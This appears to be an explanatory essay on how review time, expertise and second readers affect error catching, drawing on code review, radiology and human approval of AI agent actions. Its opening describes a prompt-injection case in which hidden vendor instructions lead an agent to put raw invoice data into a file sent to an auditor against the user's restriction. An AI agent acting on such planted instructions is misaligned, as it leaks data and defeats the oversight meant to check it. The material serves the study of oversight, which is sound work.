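# How Much Reviewer Time and Expertise Catching AI Errors Requires

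## What catching an error means and how it is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents have an approval step, where they stop before an action with outside consequences and wait for a person to accept or reject it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Someone who reads only the request has little reason to refuse it, because the mistake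 lies in what went into the file several steps earlier.

The user might stop that file after checking for three minutes but miss it after fifteen seconds. An accountant might stop it where a new employee would not. A second person might notice what the first overlooked, and a screen that showed where the file came from might help anyone. The question is how the share of errors people stop depends on how long they spend, what they know, how many of them look and what they can see. Much of the evidence comes from older kinds of checking, such as reading medical scans, reviewing program code and moderating online posts.

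### Catches, false alarms and prevalence

The catch rate is the share of errors in the reviewed items that the reviewer notices and stops. Doctors call it sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects or flags. Error prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are bad, a prevalence of 1%. A reviewer with a 70% catch rate and a 10% false alarm rate rejects 7 of the bad actions and lets 3 through, but also rejects 99 of the 990 good ones. Whoever sorts through the 106 rejected actions afterwards will find that only about 7% are bad.

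If half of the 1,000 actions are bad and the reviewer's two rates stay the same, the reviewer stops 350 bad actions and holds up 50 good ones, so nearly 88% of the rejections are correct. Many experiments use a similar mix. Hossain and colleagues, for instance, gave each of their 80 participants six harmless requests and six harmful ones. This design produces plenty of errors to count, but its share of correct rejections doesn't predict the share in a workplace where errors are rare. The catch rate may also differ there, because the rarity of errors affects how closely people look.

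### Telling good from bad, and merely rejecting more

A reviewer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and engineering, offers a way to interpret the two rates together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes this theory as a framework for human oversight of AI.

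The theory starts from the idea that every item gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Bad items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap: some good actions look odd and some bad ones look ordinary. The reviewer draws a line somewhere along this scale, called the criterion, and rejects whatever falls beyond it. The distance between the average good item and the average bad one, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells them apart. Psychologists call this distance sensitivity too, which invites confusion with the medical term; "discrimination" is a safer word. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

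d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this formula to people who check AI-assisted work. It also includes a correction for short tests, where a rate of exactly 0 or 1 would make d′ infinite: add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of errors, and treat false alarms in the same way.

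A high catch rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is skilled or just suspicious. For the reviewer in the example, z is 0.52 for the 70% catch rate and −1.28 for the 10% false alarm rate, so d′ is about 1.8. If this reviewer became more suspicious but no more skilled, d′ would stay the same, and a false alarm rate of 30% would come with a catch rate of 90%. The reviewer would then stop 9 bad actions instead of 7, but hold up 297 good ones instead of 99. A more skilled reviewer, with a d′ of about 2.6, could also stop 9 while holding up only 99.

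Both kinds of change occur in practice. Ghylin, Drury and colleagues, in *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, analysed 66 airport screeners who judged simulated X-ray images of bags for four hours or 1,000 images. The rates of catches and false alarms both fell over time while measured discrimination did not change, and the researchers concluded that the screeners had become less willing to report anything. But the screeners also spent less time searching each image, which by itself can lower both rates. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, could likewise result from a stricter standard for objecting or from less time spent looking.

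*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a shift towards rejection when five AI models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations, which came with more or less detailed accounts of the assistant's own checking. Catch rates stayed at 99% or more, partly because the evidence against each bad recommendation was always in view. In the most affected model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer, a change that measuring catch rates alone would have missed. Because the reviewers were AI models, the size of the effect is weak evidence about human reviewers.

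Reviewers' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and their readiness to refuse often change together. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants with a conventional prompt stopped 45% of the harmful requests and wrongly refused 8% of the harmless ones. Participants whose screen also showed the user's original restriction, the history of the file and the combined effect of the request stopped 76% and wrongly refused 14%. These pooled figures give a d′ of roughly 1.3 for the first group and 1.8 for the second, so the better-informed group discriminated better, but it was also readier to refuse.

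This kind of analysis has a practical limit, which Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate*. When false alarms start near zero, they have no room to fall, so nobody can tell whether a drop in catches comes from poorer discrimination or a stricter criterion. This limit applies to people at approval steps who accept almost everything, because they raise almost no false alarms.

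### What another minute buys

A simple curve describes how the catch rate might grow with time:

P(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/T)).

Here P(t) is the chance that a reviewer who has looked for t minutes has noticed an error that is present. The ceiling c is the share of errors that this reviewer could ever recognise from the evidence shown. T is the number of minutes the reviewer takes to reach about 63% of that ceiling. The curve has this shape if the chance of noticing a recognisable error that is still unnoticed is the same in every minute of looking, because the share still unnoticed then shrinks by a constant fraction each minute.

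The following catch rates come from invented values of c and T.

| Minutes spent | c = 80%, T = 2 | c = 80%, T = 1 (faster) | c = 95%, T = 2 (higher ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 51% | 37% |
| 2 | 51% | 69% | 60% |
| 4 | 69% | 79% | 82% |
| 8 | 79% | 80% | 93% |
| 16 | 80% | 80% | 95% |

Going from one minute to two adds about 19 points for the reviewer in the left-hand column, while going from eight to sixteen adds about one. More time brings a reviewer closer to their ceiling, whereas skill and better evidence can raise it. The review rate, the amount of material a person checks per hour, therefore matters most when extra time still adds many points. In the invoice case, a user who sees only the request to send report.csv has a ceiling near zero for that error, so ten more minutes with the same screen would not help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) draws a similar distinction between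 whether an overseer has access to the relevant cues and whether they are able to notice them.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes the curve from Bernard Koopman's 1946 search theory and applies it to people checking AI drafts. Lijo's version has no ceiling below 100%. The lower ceiling comes from research on soldiers looking for targets in images. According to *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), the chance that a soldier finds the target is often below 100% even with unlimited time. In one experiment it reports, with 42 observers, the best observers' ceilings were 76% above the average on blurry images and 36% above it on sharper ones.

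*Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance* (Lee, Man and Chan, 2019) provides a tidier test. Its 28 students searched for a letter X among 1,500 other letters on a magnified display. The times of the successful searches fitted an exponential curve closely (R² = 0.946), with a T of about three minutes after a delay of nearly one minute. The delay is worth adding to the model because a reviewer has to work out what an item is before finding anything wrong with it. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, a study of how people process sentences, uses a curve with such a delay, with d′ in place of the catch rate. The average times in the letter search also imply that the students gave up before finding roughly four targets in ten, although they had no time limit. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), a review of such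 experiments, explains that people choose how much evidence to gather before they decide, so an average taken at one pace measures their performance only at that pace.

The curve is best treated as a model to be tested, partly because finding an X differs greatly from judging whether an agent should delete a database. The curve also assumes a constant chance of detection per minute, which suits a searcher who keeps returning to places already seen. *A Search Model for Imperfectly Detected Targets* treats such memory-free search as one extreme and exhaustive search as the other. Someone who works through code line by line without going back would find errors at a steady pace, so the total found would rise in a straight line until the code ends. Averaging over many reviewers produces a curve again, because quick reviewers find their errors early and slow ones find theirs later.

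c and T are also not always separate. In the target-search experiments, sharper images raised the ceiling but also lengthened the average search, because observers went on to find difficult targets late. Hossain and colleagues' participants took a median of 33 seconds with the screen that spelled out the combined effect and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, so the screen's gain over the prompt mixes the effects of better evidence and more time. The curve also covers only catches, so it omits false suspicions, which more time may clear up or produce.

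### How researchers measure a catch rate

Reviewers rarely find out which errors they missed. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* gives the examples of baggage screeners and radiologists, who get essentially no feedback about misses. Measuring the catch rate therefore requires another way to find the missed errors.

One way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to insert errors on purpose, so that the right answer is known beforehand. These are called seeded errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and swapped one permission prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*,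 a post on a developer's blog, reports that people caught about two threats in three across 40,000 plays of an online approval game. Neither figure measures how often people catch errors in general. Players of a game about threats presumably expect some, whereas Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment.

Seeding has other weaknesses. Planted errors may be cruder or stranger than natural ones. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for its human testers, so readers cannot calculate their d′. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary work, which fits the "approval fatigue" that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The testers may therefore have been able to recognise far more than they stopped. The answer key can also be wrong. Players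 of the approval game disputed several verdicts, including one on a command that reads a shell configuration file. The command exposes passwords if the user keeps them in that file and is fairly harmless otherwise, but the prompt left out whether the file contained passwords.

Researchers can also track what happens to the items that reviewers approved. For example, when a cancer is found some months after a clear scan, doctors look at the scan again. This method finds real errors, but it misses silent defects, which cause no visible failure and are found only through deliberate checking. Each undiscovered defect makes the catch rate look better than it was. Results are also limited when researchers study only a selected group of items. Anthropic compared real sessions with and without manual approval, but only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, and a model graded the harm.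 That comparison can show a difference between groups of flagged sessions, but it can't provide a catch rate because nobody counted the errors in the unflagged sessions.

Lijo's remedy is a blind audit, in which an independent person checks finished work without knowing how it was produced. The audit takes a lot of work when errors are rare. In the 1,000-action example, the reviewer approves 894 actions, 3 of them bad, so an auditor would check about 300 approved actions for each bad one found. Lijo calculates that to show with 95% confidence that an AI's drafts are defective less than 0.85% of the time, someone must check 352 drafts and find no defects. Having few errors to count also makes the catch rate uncertain. Catching 7 out of 10 errors is statistically compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%.

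A third source of answers is another expert's verdict on the same items, but experts can share blind spots. If there are 10 errors, the first reviewer catches 7 and the second expert overlooks the same 3, those 3 go uncounted and the first reviewer scores 100%. An expert who knows the first verdict may also go along with it. Even the person an agent works for is an imperfect judge. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used 18 actions that the researchers had labelled in advance, 11 that the task required and 7 that went too far, and afterwards asked participants whether they were fine with what the agent had done. The list participants judged at the end included only actions that had gone ahead, so it could reveal regretted approvals but not needless refusals.

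### Four views on where the effort should go

Some people would give reviewers more time because they believe most reviewers stop looking while there are still errors they could recognise. Others would prefer more expert reviewers, since extra time does not help someone who would not recognise the error. Advocates of double reading want two people to judge the same item, preferably blinded, so that the second does not know the first one's verdict and is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Others want software to check everything first and escalate only selected items, sending them to a person or to a more expert person and letting the rest through.

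## The case for giving reviewers more time

Supporters of more time argue that the other remedies depend on it. An expert who scrolls past a faulty line misses it just as a beginner would, a second reader who also hurries adds little, and putting more information on the screen helps only if the reviewer reads it. Time is also easy to control, because a manager can see how long each review took and set a minimum before approval, even without knowing which items contain errors.

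Haste plausibly causes misses in both medicine and programming. A radiologist who looks straight at an abnormality may still fail to recognise it if they look for less than half a second to a second, depending on the type of scan. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), programmers under deadline pressure may inspect changes hastily and be more likely to miss defects. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) notes that attention also tends to drop towards the end of a long change. On this view, setting a minimum time per item should come before spending on experts or second readers.

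### Reading code slowly

Michael Fagan introduced formal code inspection at IBM in 1976. He tried many arrangements and settled on a procedure for inspecting up to 250 lines at a time, according to *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*, a 2006 book from the software company SmartBear. Later research has also looked at how fast reviewers go through code.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers had followed the Personal Software Process, in which programmers review their own designs and code before testing and log their time and defects. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviews found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. The review rate still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for each developer's ability. At 200 lines an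 hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line and two hours on a 400-line change.

Researchers can use these logs to estimate a catch rate, which they can't do from a count of defects found. Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, explain that programmers record when each defect arose and when they removed it, so a defect that slips through a review and turns up in testing counts as a miss. In their data, from about 90 programmers on a training course, code reviews caught 62% of the defects made while coding. The true rate is probably lower, because defects that both review and testing missed never entered the logs.

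The Personal Software Process recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines an hour. However, Kemerer and Paulk did not set each developer's pace, so finding many defects might partly explain why some reviews were slow. Vallespir and Nichols describe a scheme that counts time spent correcting a defect during a review as review time. If Kemerer and Paulk's logs followed the same rule, a review that found many defects would look slow partly because its time included the repairs.

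The developers were also checking their own work. Authors tend to see what they expect to see, but they know what the code is meant to do. A person who approves an AI agent's code has to work that out first, so even 200 lines an hour may be too fast for them.

A larger but weaker study comes from SmartBear, which sells code review software. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used the company's tool to review 2,500 changes totalling 3.2 million lines. SmartBear's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, advises reviewers to review fewer than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the full study also recommends spending at least five minutes even on a single line.

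SmartBear based this advice on defect density, the number of defects found per 1,000 lines, which it used to measure how effective a review was. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Suppose one reviewer finds 3 of the 10 defects in a change, and another finds both defects in a change of the same length. The first review has the higher defect density, even though it caught 30% of the defects and the second caught all of them. Of the 300 reviews that SmartBear examined closely, 61% found no defects, which could mean either that the code was clean or that the reviewer read it carelessly.

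Reviewers found hardly any defects in code that its authors had annotated before the review. SmartBear concluded that the authors had already fixed their mistakes while writing the notes, and cited reviewers who argued with the notes as evidence that reviewers were still thinking. Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less questioning. Low defect density alone can't settle the disagreement, because it could result from either fewer errors in the code or reviewers catching a smaller share of them.

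The speed limit has a related weakness. Reviewers found a fairly steady number of defects per hour, around 15, whatever the size of the change. Defect density is defects per hour divided by lines per hour, so 15 an hour works out at 75 defects per 1,000 lines for someone reading 200 lines an hour and 15 for someone reading 1,000 lines an hour. Faster reviewers may miss more defects, since people who give each line a fifth of the time might find a fifth of the defects. But the figures would look much the same if each defect took about four minutes to discuss and record, so that faulty code slowed its reviewers down. Separating the two explanations would require setting the reviewers' pace.

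### Radiologists at double speed

An experiment published in 2015 had five fully qualified radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed.

These figures allow a rough test of the time curve. If the ceiling is 100%, the share of errors still unnoticed after time t is e^(−t/T), so halving the time turns that share into its square root. A miss rate of 10% should then rise to √0.10, or about 32%. The observed rate was 27%, which fits a slightly lower ceiling better.

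| Ceiling | Misses at half the time | Misses at normal time | Misses at twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 27% | 10% | 5% |
| 92% | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Observed | 27% | 10% | not tested |

All three curves predict a good deal of harm from rushing, but they differ on how much slowing down would help. Doubling the normal time would remove nine-tenths of the misses under the first curve but only a fifth under the third. The case for giving reviewers more time depends on which curve is right, and the experiment did not test reviewers with more than the normal time.

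The test is also imprecise. With 60 cases at each speed, the true miss rate at normal speed could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%, so the first curve predicts between 22% and 45% at double speed. The percentages are also shares of all cases, and some of the scans may have contained no serious abnormality to miss. If only 30 of the 60 scans at each speed contained one, the miss rates were 20% and 53%, and the first curve would predict 45% at double speed.

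Five radiologists are too few to show how radiologists in general respond to haste. Four of them made more major misses when they read faster. If speed made no difference and each reader were equally likely to do better or worse, four or more would still do worse nearly one time in five. The reported significance test (P = 0.032) makes the evidence look stronger because it treats the 120 readings as independent, although each radiologist contributed 24. Being told to work at twice their usual pace may also have distracted the readers. Even so, this is better evidence of cause than the code studies provide, because the researchers chose the speed and assigned the scans at random.

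### Why readings with errors can take longer

Studies of ordinary hospital work often find no such effect. *Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) compared 564 brain and spine examinations that contained an error with 1,019 that did not, matched by radiologist and type of examination. The readings with errors took longer, averaging 16.3 minutes against 14.8. The difference became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the number of examinations in the shift.

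A smaller London study found almost no difference in reading time. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) reports that the radiologist Stefan Lazic took 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays on which a colleague had missed something and compared each with a similar one that the same colleague had read correctly. The CT scans with misses had taken 25.8 minutes to read, and the others 25.0. With so few scans and such varied reading times, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about 8 minutes less to nearly 10 minutes more for the scans with misses.

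Results like these can appear even when extra time helps on every scan, because hard cases both take longer and produce more errors. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 easy scans in 10 minutes each and errs on 2% of them, and reads 20 hard scans in 20 minutes each and errs on 20%. The scans with errors take about 17 minutes on average, and the rest about 12. Hurrying the hard scans would still lead to more errors. Matching by type of examination removes only part of this problem, since two brain scans can differ greatly in difficulty.

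Interruptions could have a similar effect. Ivanovic and colleagues measured the time since the radiologist finished the previous report, which includes any phone calls in between. A call could lengthen the recorded time and also make the radiologist lose their place.

Comparisons between people have a different bias, because skilled readers are often fast. Expert radiologists find abnormalities sooner than trainees and make fewer errors, so a hospital that ranked its staff by speed might find its quickest readers among its most accurate. This bias can't explain the results of Ivanovic or Lazic, who compared readings by the same person. But the speed of skilled readers is a reason not to set a single minimum reading time for everyone, since it would mostly slow down people who don't need more time.

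One way to avoid the problem of hard cases is to time reviewers only when they find nothing. Obaro, Plumb and colleagues (2019), in *Computed tomographic colonography*, did this for seven radiologists who read 5,191 scans of the colon. They compared how long each radiologist spent on scans reported as clear with how often that radiologist found polyps (growths that can turn into cancer) that doctors later confirmed. Slower radiologists found somewhat more, and a 16% increase in reading time went with a 1% increase in the detection rate. Around 90% of the positive findings that doctors followed up proved correct, and this share was not clearly related to speed, so the slower readers weren't simply reporting more suspicions.

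A larger study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, shows that simply comparing inspection times can exaggerate how much extra time helps. Khader, Artoul and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, analysed 31,780 procedures by withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends drawing the camera back out while inspecting the bowel. Doctors found an adenoma, a type of polyp, in 8% of procedures in the quarter with the shortest withdrawal times and 36% in the quarter with the longest. But removing a polyp takes time, so finding one makes the withdrawal longer. When the researchers timed each of 107 doctors only on procedures that found nothing, an extra minute was associated with a detection rate about 1.5 percentage points higher. Their model based on all withdrawal times, including any minutes spent removing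 polyps, had estimated more than twice that increase per minute, with detection rising from 13.6% at six minutes to 21.0% at eight.

Neither study proves that the extra minutes caused the extra findings, since careful doctors may be both slower and better at spotting polyps. But if skilled people tend to work faster, that would hide a benefit of time, and both studies still linked more time to more findings. They also show that the positive result isn't limited to five radiologists working at an unnatural speed.

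### What the extra time costs

Slower reviews take up hours that reviewers could spend on other items. Shull and Seaman (2008) examined this tradeoff at NASA in *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*. They collected records of 2,529 inspections of code, designs and other documents, and 627 of these had the figures needed to test NASA's recommended number of pages per hour.

| Average per inspection | Within the recommended page rate | Outside it |
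|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| Defects found per page | 1.84 | 0.30 |
| Effort in person-hours | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Defects found per person-hour | 1.08 | 1.75 |

Inspections at the recommended rate found about twice as many defects but took nearly three times the effort. The extra 10 hours or so yielded about 7 more defects, or 0.7 an hour, compared with 1.75 an hour for the other inspections. This is a rough estimate, because the averages for defects and effort come from partly different sets of inspections. Effort also rises with the number of people in the room, so the table doesn't separate the effect of slower reading from that of larger teams. The right-hand column may also include inspections that were too slow as well as ones that were too fast.

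The benefit may also have faded. In the data from 1995 onwards, inspections at the recommended rate found 4.4 defects and the others 4.1, a difference that chance could easily produce. An earlier analysis had shown a benefit in these years too, but it disappeared after Shull and Seaman corrected records in which some NASA centres had entered the total hours of everyone present as the length of the meeting. Only 23 of the newer inspections followed the recommended rate, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. As with the Cisco figures, the total number of defects present is unknown.

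Longer sessions have a drawback, because people tire. In a study by Obaro and colleagues, 12.3% of the first colon scans that a radiologist read in a day led to a confirmed polyp, compared with 7.6% of the fifth and later ones. Faster reading explains only part of this decline. Radiologists sped up over the day at one hospital but spent as long on late scans as on early ones at the other, and Obaro and colleagues describe the decline as consistent across both. Radiologists may also have read the more suspicious scans first, although both hospitals normally worked in date order.

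SmartBear's limit of an hour or so therefore has some support, but not from the calculation in its summary. AgileConnection's article concludes that nobody should review for more than an hour because nobody should review more than 400 lines or go faster than 400 lines an hour. But reviewing 400 lines within that speed limit takes at least an hour, so the calculation gives a minimum time rather than a maximum. At NASA, meetings of more than two hours found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 in shorter ones. However, only 36 meetings ran that long, and they found fewer than half as many defects per hour of effort as the shorter ones.

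Busy shifts combine haste and tiredness. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) reports that radiologists made 1.34 known errors per 1,000 examinations in shifts of up to 19 examinations and 3.03 in shifts of 67 to 90. Over nine hours, the lighter shifts would allow at least 28 minutes per examination and the busier ones 8 minutes or less. The researchers recommend a limit of 19 to 26 examinations per shift, but they chose the cut-off points that best separated high and low error rates in their own data, and they didn't account for shift length or scan difficulty.

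Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advised in 2012 that a radiologist should read at most six CT or MRI examinations an hour, or two if they are complex, and its Japanese counterpart set a limit of four in 2022. The United States has no such guideline. American opponents of a limit argue that nobody has established a safe speed, and that a limit without more staff leaves scans unread, which can also harm patients.

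They also object to measuring time per image. In one American lawsuit over a missed brain bleed, the patient's lawyer pointed out that the radiologist had spent about half a second on each image. But a radiologist with an ordinary load of 34 abdominal scans a day, at 679 images a scan, has only about 1.1 seconds for each. Cutting the same scan into slices a fifth as thick would produce five times as many images of the same anatomy. A minimum time per action for approving an AI agent's work would have the same problem, because an agent can do one job in three steps or thirty.

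### Where more time stops helping

Radiologists miss more cancers on a single chest X-ray when they see it for a second or less than when they have four seconds, but in some experiments four seconds worked about as well as unlimited time. They almost always noticed obvious cancers, even after a quarter of a second, and sometimes missed subtle ones however long they looked. In colonoscopy, extra time helps for longer. Khader and colleagues found that the gains from a slower withdrawal shrank beyond about seven minutes, close to the eight-minute average that American specialist societies have recommended for normal procedures since 2024.

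Beyond that point, looking longer can also do harm. When trainee radiologists searched images, their late observations were more often false alarms than real findings. The time curve and defect counts such as those from Cisco and NASA don't include false alarms.

Making people work faster than their normal pace very probably causes misses. The double-speed experiment supports this directly, the chest X-ray results agree with it, and hard cases could readily explain the contrary hospital studies. The evidence that people catch more when they work slower than normal is weaker. It comes from comparisons between doctors and from programmers whose pace the researchers did not set, and it shows mostly modest gains for each added minute.

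The minimum useful review time therefore depends on the task. Extra time may well help a lot when reviewers approve an agent's request after 16 seconds, the median for the conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, or when content moderators decide in seconds. It probably helps much less when a radiologist has already spent half an hour on a colon scan.

People who are required to take longer may not spend the extra time looking. When researchers slowed people's responses in a laboratory search for rare targets, error rates did not appear to change. A delay built into an approval screen could fail in the same way, because the reviewer can wait for the button to become active without reading anything.

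## The case for more expert reviewers

Making reviewers wait does not help if they don't know what a bad action looks like. For example, the strcpy function in the C programming language copies text without checking whether it fits the space reserved for it, so text that is too long can overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. A reviewer who doesn't know this can study the line for an hour without seeing a problem that a more knowledgeable reviewer may notice within seconds.

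People who want more expert reviewers argue that skill limits the share of errors a reviewer can catch, however long the review takes. With the invented values used earlier, a reviewer who can catch at most 95% of the errors catches 80% in less than four minutes, while one who can catch at most 80% never quite reaches that level. Experts also tend to work faster, so the hours saved may cover part of their higher pay. The other remedies need skill too. A second reader with the same gap in knowledge misses the same error, and software that escalates a suspicious command has to send it to someone who can judge it.

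"Expertise" can mean years in the job, knowledge of a field such as accounting, knowledge of a particular system such as one company's code, or practice at finding a certain kind of fault. These often go together, but not always. In the invoice case, an accountant from another firm would recognise raw invoice rows at once, but only someone who knew the task would also know that the auditor should get just totals.

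### Overlooked or misjudged

Radiologists distinguish perceptual errors, where the reader doesn't notice an abnormality, from interpretive errors, where the reader notices it and draws the wrong conclusion. More time would probably not help much with many interpretive errors, so the case for expert reviewers is stronger if such errors are common.

Studies disagree on whether perceptual or interpretive errors are more common. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies in which a second radiologist read the same scans. In one, radiologists re-read 206 CT scans of injured patients from other hospitals and classed 70% of the discrepancies as interpretive and 26% as perceptual. In another, of 362 examinations from outside hospitals, 64% of the errors were perceptual. Health Imaging's *Medical center urges others to utilize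 secondary imaging reads* describes a set of MRI scans in which the largest group of errors, 34.3%, came from faulty reasoning, such as misidentifying an abnormality. Part of the disagreement may come from how errors are classified. If a report doesn't mention a shadow, nobody can be sure whether the radiologist overlooked it or saw it and dismissed it.

A perceptual error can also result from a lack of skill. According to AuntMinnie's *Reading volume affects mammography performance*, the radiology researcher Mohammed Rawashdeh and colleagues attributed 60% of diagnostic mistakes in radiology to perception. The causes they listed included not knowing how to search an image and being unable to recognise an abnormality, neither of which more time would fix.

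An online experiment with 146 participants, most of them software developers, came closer to separating inattention from inability. They reviewed code that failed to check data coming from outside the program, then reviewed it again after a prompt. The prompt helped, but many still could not find the flaw unless the code made a familiar kind of attack visible. More attention probably would not have helped those reviewers. Others may not be looking for flaws at all. Çalikli and Bacchelli note that developers often miss even well-known, easily detected vulnerabilities, and that early evidence suggests reviewers' attitudes and habits are an important cause.

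### When a specialist reads the scan again

Geijer and Geijer found that the share of scans with a significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22% across studies. In the studies at both extremes, the second reader was a subspecialist, a radiologist who concentrates on one part of the body or one group of patients. Specialists in brain imaging re-read 1,081 emergency head scans and found 4 clinically significant errors. At a children's hospital, specialists in children's imaging disagreed in major ways with 22% of the reports on 773 cases referred from other hospitals. The second reader's knowledge of a field apparently matters more when the first reader is less familiar with it.

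Subspecialists who re-read scans generally changed many reports, and Geijer and Geijer concluded that having specialists read scans in the first place might be more efficient than adding second readers. One study they reviewed allows a fairly direct comparison between more and less specialised reviewers. Radiologists without the relevant subspecialty had reported on 1,303 body scans outside normal hours. Core members of an abdominal imaging team re-read 742 of them and found major discrepancies in 4.4%, while less specialised colleagues re-read the other 561 and found major discrepancies in 2.0%. The core members may have noticed more errors, but they may also have received harder scans or been quicker to disagree.

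When a second radiologist changes a report, the change may be wrong. Suppose the first radiologist is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans that each have a yes-or-no answer, the second radiologist's mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, and the second verdict always stands. The number of errors fixed and the number introduced then both depend on how often the second radiologist is wrong.

| Second reader's errors per 1,000 scans | Reports changed | Errors corrected | New errors introduced |
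|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 108 | 99 | 9 |
| 50 | 140 | 95 | 45 |
| 100 | 180 | 90 | 90 |

The second reader in the bottom row is no better than the first, and changes the most reports while leaving as many errors as before. The second reader in the middle row removes a net 50 errors. But in studies of subspecialists, researchers often also treated the second reading as the correct answer. By that method, the middle reader would appear to have made 140 corrections.

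Later diagnoses suggest that most of the specialists' changes corrected real errors. When doctors eventually confirmed the patient's diagnosis, the second reading was more accurate than the first in 90% of cases at the children's hospital and in 84% in a study of 4,534 brain and spine scans. These percentages may not hold for all changed reports, because patients with a confirmed diagnosis are likely to be sicker than the rest.

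Many corrections remove false alarms without raising the catch rate. When specialists re-read 398 abdominal examinations, half of the important discrepancies were findings that the first radiologist had overstated. Some corrections also make no difference to treatment. In a study of 512 injured patients, the second reader disagreed with 30% of the reports, but doctors changed the care of only 2.3% of the patients.

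Specialists can also catch more errors while raising more false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Second opinions change half of breast imaging results* reports on patients who asked a cancer centre for a second opinion. Doctors took tissue samples from 87 lesions, including 28 that the first radiologist had not recommended sampling. They found 23 cancers, 8 of which the first reading had missed. If all 8 were among the 28 extra samples, about 20 patients had a needle put into a harmless lesion. That may be justified for cancer, but an office that delayed 20 good AI actions to stop 8 bad ones would have to consider the harm from the delays.

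The clearest evidence that specialists are better at telling real findings from false alarms comes from chest scans of 841 patients with bowel cancer. The ordinary reading caught 74% of the true findings, with a false alarm rate of 1%, while a chest specialist caught 92% with almost no false alarms. But specialists don't always do better. Across 485,661 chest X-rays, chest specialists and other radiologists had about the same overall rate of wrong diagnoses, although the non-specialists made more mistakes that looked obvious afterwards. Geijer and Geijer warn that several biases complicate this comparison.

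### Thousands of mammograms a year

Breast screening offers far more data on practice, because the same people make the same judgement thousands of times. Readers must examine at least 480 mammograms (breast X-rays) a year in the United States, 2,000 in Australia and 5,000 under European guidelines. Britain originally based its figure of 5,000 on expert opinion. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) tested whether volume matters, using the records of 759 readers in England who examined 6.1 million women's mammograms over three years.

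| Mammograms read per year | Women recalled for tests, per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58 | 7.6 | 12.9% |
| 5,000 | 53 | 7.6 | 14.4% |
| 10,000 | 45 | 7.7 | 17.0% |

Readers with more practice found as many cancers while recalling fewer healthy women. When the first reader examined 2,000 mammograms a year, the second reader caught 0.97 cancers per 1,000 women that the first had missed, compared with 0.46 when the first reader examined 15,000. Busy readers may therefore miss fewer cancers. But at many centres the second reader knows the first reader's verdict, and might hesitate to contradict a colleague who reads 15,000 a year. The figures also do not give the share of cancers that readers caught, because the records did not link readers to cancers that appeared between screenings.

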